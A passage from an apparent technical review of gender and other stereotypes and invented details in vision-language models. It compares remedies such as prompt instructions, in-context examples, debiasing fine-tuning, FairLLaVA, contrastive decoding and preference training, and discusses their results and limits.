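Models with nearly the same image encoder and language model can still produce very different stories. Shikra, an open model from 2023 that can point to places in a picture, uses a Vicuna with 7 billion parameters and CLIP's ViT-L/14. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a Vicuna of the same size and a higher-resolution version of the same encoder. In VLBiasBench, Shikra's gaps in tone were more than twice as large as LLaVA-1.5-7B's for race and religion, and almost three times as large for gender.

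The multiple-choice results vary in a similar way. Three models in that test use Vicuna-13B, but on questions that the context left open, InstructBLIP was right 4% of the time, LLaVA-1.5 28% and MiniGPT-4 32%. The language model alone is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will guess. The connector, the instruction data and whether the language model was frozen or tuned could all matter, and these models differ in several of them at once.

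A cleaner test of the encoder would keep the language model, connector design and training data fixed, as An and colleagues did for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, but use questions about people instead of objects and documents. Running PAIRS or FOCUS on their models would show how much the choice of encoder affects stereotypes in the answers.

### What attention maps can add

Some researchers look for bias inside the network instead of changing its parts. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which set how much weight each token gives to the others. Raj and colleagues used the tool LVLM-Interpret to display these weights for a picture of a man and a woman cooking in similar kitchens, paired with the question "Who should I hire as a chef?"

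The attention weights, averaged over the network, were spread evenly across the picture. A more detailed map showed more attention to the man's face and body than to the woman's. Four heads in layer 32 gave especially high weight to the link between regions of the picture and the word "man". Raj and colleagues interpret this to mean that certain heads in the language model encode an association between men and expert cooking.

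The case study covers only a few pictures, and the attention could be a result of the answer, not its cause. A model that writes "man" would probably attend more to the part of the picture that shows a man, whatever led it to choose that word. Switching off the four heads and repeating the question would test the interpretation. If the model still chose the man as often as before across many pictures, with the two people swapping sides, those heads would not be responsible for the preference.

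## Attempts to reduce stereotypes and invented details

Researchers have tried to reduce stereotypes and invented details by changing the prompt, the model's weights or how the model picks words. These attempts also provide evidence about causes, because a change that reduces a fault must affect something the fault depends on. The change may still not reveal where the fault began.

### Adding an instruction to the prompt

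The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Howard and colleagues tried five such sentences, one of which tells the model not to judge people by race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. They added each to their request for five keywords about a person and recalculated MaxToxicity, the difference between the most and least toxic answers in a matched set. The table gives the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity for pictures that vary physical characteristics and gender, calculated from the published changes.

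| Model | No added instruction | First instruction | Fourth instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The fourth instruction cut the gap by more than half for LLaVA-1.5-13B but barely changed it for BakLLaVA. All five instructions made LLaVA-Gemma worse. Howard and colleagues suggest that this model, with only 2 billion parameters, may be too small to follow several instructions at once. Alternatively, mentioning race and body type may draw a weak model's attention to them.

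LLaVA-1.5's image tokens don't depend on the prompt, so its language model received the same visual information about the person with and without the instruction. The encoder's output alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model gives an offensive keyword. The InstructBLIP result is harder to interpret, because its Q-Former also receives the instruction and may produce different image tokens.

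A toxicity score doesn't measure whether an instruction also weakens milder stereotypes, such as calling only women nurses. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tested three of the same instructions on questions about traits, skills and jobs. Across five models, the average share of occupations with a significant gender gap fell from 56% to 41%, but the average share of personality traits with such a gap fell only from 86% to 80%.

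### Example captions in the prompt

Users can also steer a model by putting a few captioned pictures in the prompt before the one they want described. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested how the people in these examples affect six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used up to eight examples, showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each, or a random selection.

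In one task, models had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". In photographs of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, but for only 9.7% after eight examples of women. Phi-3.5-Vision misgendered 67.5% of the men after examples of women and 9.4% after examples of men. The weights and test photographs were the same in both conditions, so a model's gender errors can depend heavily on the examples that come before the picture.

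The effect was much smaller in captions. Phi-3.5-Vision gave the wrong gender for 2.25% of women after examples of men and 0.79% after examples of women, while Qwen3-VL showed no such pattern. On general questions about pictures, the examples barely changed the gap between men and women. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples matter only when the answer contains gendered words. This fits their results, but they did not design their questions to reveal stereotypes, so it may not hold for a question such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?"

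Giving a model balanced examples did not always work better than giving it none. Phi-3.5-Vision's error rates on COCO captions differed between men and women by 0.09 percentage points without examples and by 0.75 points with eight balanced examples. Choosing the examples most similar to the test picture widened the gap to over 2 points, partly because the pool of examples contained twice as many men as women.

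Xiang and colleagues also replaced the example photographs with generated pictures and kept the captions. The models then mentioned gender less often, and most made slightly fewer gender errors when they did mention it. Most of the reductions were below half a percentage point, or about five pictures for each gender in a test set with 1,065 of each. That is too little to recommend the method with much confidence, though it adds no computation when the model is in use because the pictures need to be generated only once.

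### Retraining models to treat "yes" and "no" alike

Retraining changes a model for every later user. The 22-model study tried it on five models, using questions such as whether a person would be a good carpenter. For a picture $v$ and question $q$, the penalty was

$$\ell(v, q) = \left|p(\text{yes} \mid v, q) - 0.5\right| + \left|p(\text{no} \mid v, q) - 0.5\right|$$

The researchers chose a target of 0.5 because a model could satisfy a simpler penalty by lowering both probabilities and no longer answering in the required format. They used half the traits, skills and occupations only for testing, so a model could not do well by memorizing the training questions.

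They minimized this penalty in several ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the layers of the language model, while LoRA trains only small added matrices. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns 20 vectors, which the program inserts near the start of the prompt as if they were words. Pruning removes parts of the network that matter a lot for the penalty but little for MME, the test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. The estimated importance of a weight $w$ is

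$$I(w) = \left| \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\, w \right|$$

which approximates how much the penalty would change if $w$ became zero. The table gives averages over the five models, with the added instructions for comparison. MMBench is a general test of understanding pictures.

| Method | Traits with a gap | Skills with a gap | Occupations with a gap | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
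| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | 0.60 | 1774 |
| Added instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | 0.53 | 1728 |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | 0.24 | 762 |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | 0.38 | 1474 |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | 0.05 | 864 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | 0.45 | 1470 |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | 0.54 | 1532 |

Prompt tuning removed most of the measured bias, but it also cut the models' scores on both general tests by more than half, and a loss of general ability can itself make a model look less biased. The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, or LoRA to preserve more of the model's other abilities. The penalty may directly cause part of the drop on MME, because it trains the model to favor neither "yes" nor "no", and every MME question has one of those answers.

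Although bias fell on average, fine-tuning increased it in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did. In InternVL2-8B, the most biased, fine-tuning halved the share of traits with a gap and almost eliminated the gaps for skills and occupations. The researchers suggest that the method may be too aggressive for models with little bias. It is also possible that fine-tuning made the model's probabilities vary less from picture to picture, so that smaller gaps counted as significant. Publishing the size of LLaVA-1.5-13B's gaps before and after fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

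This penalty also doesn't encourage the correct answer, "unsure". It is lowest when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, which leaves "unsure" with a probability of zero. In the researchers' examples, all three options ended up about equally likely, probably because the order of the options varied in training. A program that drew its answers at random from these probabilities would treat men and women alike, but about two-thirds of its answers would be unfounded.

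These results also do not show what happens outside multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned to balance "yes" and "no" might still write "nurse" when describing the woman in scrubs. Running the retrained models on the open-ended prompts from PAIRS would test this.

### Removing information about a person's group

Another approach is to make the model's internal vectors less informative about who is in the picture. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, applied it to medical images, where a model may write less accurate reports for some groups of patients. They trained a small classifier to guess a patient's age group, sex or race from the language model's internal vectors. They then adjusted the connector and LoRA matrices to make those guesses uninformative. If $h_i$ is the vector for patient $i$, $g_i$ is the patient's group and $\phi$ is the probability the classifier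 gives to a group, the penalty over $B$ patients is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log \phi(g_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \log \phi(g_i \mid h_j)$$

The first term is high when the classifier can identify a patient's group from that patient's own vector. The second term measures how well it can identify the group from other patients' vectors. If the vectors carry no information about the group, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero. The usual training on reports continues at the same time, so the model can't just lower the penalty by discarding all the information in the vectors.

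The classifier adds only about 57,000 parameters. Training on about 400,000 chest X-rays took 17 hours on eight processors. A bigger practical problem is that every training picture needs labels for the patient's group, which many medical datasets lack.

The main results use a score that combines accuracy and fairness. If $M$ is the overall accuracy score and $\Delta$ the largest difference between groups, the combined score is

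$$\frac{M}{1 + \Delta}$$

This formula can make a tiny change look large. On PadChest, a set of Spanish chest X-rays, FairLLaVA's combined score for gender was 15.06, compared with 12.90 for LLaVA-Rad, an existing X-ray model. The published figures imply that the gap between men and women fell from 0.19 points to 0.04 on a scale of 100, while overall accuracy barely changed. The much larger gap between age groups fell from 3.9 points to 3.4.

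A comparison on another set of X-rays is more informative because Bhosale and colleagues measured the gap for each attribute (age, race and sex) among patients who matched on the other two. The age gap was 7.3 points for FairLLaVA and 10.4 for LLaVA-Rad. The race gaps were 3.3 and 3.6, and the sex gaps were 1.1 and 1.2. The method therefore appears to help, mainly with age.

It may be less suitable for ordinary photographs. A report on a broken rib rarely needs to mention the patient's sex, but a useful description of a family photograph often has to distinguish a woman from a man. If the language model can no longer tell that the person in scrubs looks like a woman, it can't use her gender to guess her job, but it can't mention her gender when asked either. The association between women and nursing could also remain in the language model and affect its answers again as soon as a user writes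 "she".

### Comparing remedies with careful ordinary training

A remedy can look effective because researchers compare it with a badly trained model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, examined this problem in image classifiers, which choose labels such as "wavy hair" but don't write text. They carefully tuned the optimization method and learning rate for ordinary training, then compared it with 13 other methods on seven image datasets.

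They require that a remedy should not make the model worse for anyone. If $R_g$ is the average error for group $g$, then for every group

$$R_g(\text{remedy}) \le R_g(\text{ordinary training})$$

This rules out a method that closes a gap by making the model less accurate for the group it served best. Most of the methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat the well-tuned model. One of them, DFR, met the standard on all seven sets when tested on the pictures the researchers used to select their models, but on only two when tested on new pictures.

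RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness, was the most reliable method. It makes random changes to the training pictures, such as rotating them or shifting their colors, and it met the standard on all seven sets with new pictures. But a method can meet the standard without making the groups more equal. The published averages show that RandAugment slightly widened the accuracy gap between groups on five of the seven sets, because the group that was already ahead gained more.

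Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models but did not try to reduce their bias. Larger versions were not consistently fairer. In LLaVA-1.6, the average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter version to 7.3 in the 34-billion version, while in Gemma 3 it fell from 10.5 points in the 4-billion version to 3.2 in the 27-billion version.

These results concern labels, so they can't show whether any of the 13 methods would change how a model describes people. But they suggest a control that the retraining experiments on vision-language models lacked: retraining the same five models for equally long on ordinary questions and measuring the gender gaps again. If the gaps also shrank, the special penalty would explain less of the original reduction.

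### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding is a remedy for invented details that requires no training. Sicong Leng and colleagues adapted it to vision-language models in 2023. At each step, the program runs the model once with the picture $v$ and once with a copy $v'$ that random noise has made hard to recognize. It then favors the words that the clear picture makes more likely:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a_i) \propto \frac{p(a_i \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})^{1+\alpha}}{p(a_i \mid v', q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})^{\alpha}}$$

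Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the woman in scrubs is holding a phone. After "She is holding a", the model gives "clipboard" a probability of 0.40 whether the picture is clear or noisy, because the guess comes from the words alone. It gives "phone" 0.30 with the clear picture and 0.10 with the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, "clipboard" scores $0.40^2/0.40 = 0.40$ and "phone" scores $0.30^2/0.10 = 0.90$, so the program writes "phone" instead of "clipboard".

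Dividing by a very small probability could promote an absurd word, so the program first discards words far less likely than the most likely word given the clear picture. The main drawback is that computation roughly doubles, because the model runs twice for every token.

The same formula can strengthen a stereotype. Suppose the model gives "nurse" 0.7 and "doctor" 0.3 for a woman in scrubs, and the reverse for a man. If the noise hides the person's gender, the model gives both words 0.5 for the noisy picture. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "nurse" rises to 0.84 for the woman and falls to 0.16 for the man, so the gap grows from 40 points to about 69. The method amplifies the effect of anything visible only in the clear picture, including a feminine face. If the model gives the same probabilities for both pictures, the method changes nothing. A researcher could test this prediction by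 running PAIRS with and without contrastive decoding.

### Training on people's preferences

Preference training changes the model itself, using comparisons between answers. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used it to build LLaVA-RLHF. They first instruction-tuned a model with LLaVA's design, which they call LLaVA-SFT+. Crowd workers then read pairs of its answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if both were equally accurate. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000.

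A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If $r$ is the score it gives an answer, $a^+$ the answer people preferred and $a^-$ the other one, the training penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(v, q, a^+) - r(v, q, a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The researchers then trained LLaVA-SFT+ to write high-scoring answers, with another penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

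In early trials the reward model sometimes missed invented details because it had started as a copy of LLaVA-SFT+ and shared its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it extra information, such as the five human captions for a COCO picture. The captions make an invented clipboard easier to detect, but if one calls the woman in scrubs a nurse, it could lead the reward model to favor that guess. Sun and colleagues also penalized long answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

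LLaVA-RLHF scored 82.7% on POPE. It did 60% better than other models on MMHal-Bench, the researchers' own test of hallucination. That test has only 96 questions, and the researchers chose ones that the original LLaVA had trouble with, which exaggerates any lead over LLaVA. Preference training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 85.2 to 95.6 on a general test graded by GPT-4, but that score also reflects helpfulness, not just accuracy.

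Two of their examples show how these aims can conflict. For a photograph with a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, LLaVA-SFT+ answered "the Houston airport". LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental, one of the city's two main airports, though the reference answer mentions only the welcome sign. When asked the gender of a motorcycle's rider in a picture with no rider, LLaVA-SFT+ said the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF answered that the picture didn't give enough information to tell, and that one shouldn't assume someone's gender from appearance.

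Later models trained on feedback have made clearer progress on hallucination. For example, LLaVA-RLAIF-V's error rate was less than a third of LLaVA-1.5's in the tests by Lai and colleagues.

### Does reducing one fault reduce the other?

Tests for gender bias do not support the idea, suggested by the motorcycle answer, that a model trained to avoid hallucination might also stop making assumptions about people. In the 22-model study, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF had significant gender gaps for 53% of occupations, while most LLaVA-1.5 models had them for fewer than 40%. It also had significant gaps for 90% of personality traits, but every model in the study was above 65%. The smaller LLaVA-RLHF, however, had the fewest gaps of any model for work skills.

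In GenderBias-VL, Xiao and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with two models trained on human feedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. The first three columns give the average change, in percentage points, when the researchers switched the gender in the picture, the question or both.

| Model | Both | Picture only | Wording only | Accuracy | Accuracy change when options swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
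| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.91 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 59.08 | 81.08 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 4.15 | 3.01 | 3.61 | 63.04 | 71.24 |
| RLHF-V | 6.96 | 10.46 | 7.36 | 72.34 | 15.09 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have introduced people's biases. But LLaVA-RLHF differs from LLaVA-1.5 in more than feedback. It has the original LLaVA's single-matrix connector and 220,000 instruction examples (98,000 LLaVA conversations and 122,000 examples from three other sets), while LLaVA-1.5 has 665,000. LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers also depended more on the order of the options, which can hide bias. RLHF-V's results are hard to interpret too, because the test didn't include a version of it without the feedback. It had the highest bias of the 15 open models when both the picture and wording changed, but it was also among the more accurate ones.

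The increase in LLaVA-RLHF's bias came mostly from gender words. Its bias was 1.96 points higher than LLaVA-1.5-13B's when only the wording changed, and 0.46 points higher when only the picture changed. This suggests that the language model contributed more to the increase than the vision encoder did, though the cause could just as easily be the different instruction data as the feedback.

LLaVA-SFT+ would be a much better comparison for LLaVA-RLHF because it is the same model before preference training. Testing both on POPE and GenderBias-VL would show whether the feedback reduced hallucination and how it affected gender bias. Neither bias study included LLaVA-SFT+.

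FairLens compared finished models and did not test a remedy. Llama 3.2 Vision did best on differences between groups and worst on unsupported answers. FairLLaVA comes closer to testing a remedy for both problems, since Bhosale and colleagues measured both the accuracy of its reports and the gaps between patients. On PadChest, it scored 40.0 on a test that counts clinically important errors, compared with 39.8 for LLaVA-Rad, so narrowing the gaps did not noticeably improve or harm accuracy. Omitting a disease can lower this score as much as inventing one, so the comparison can't isolate unsupported claims.
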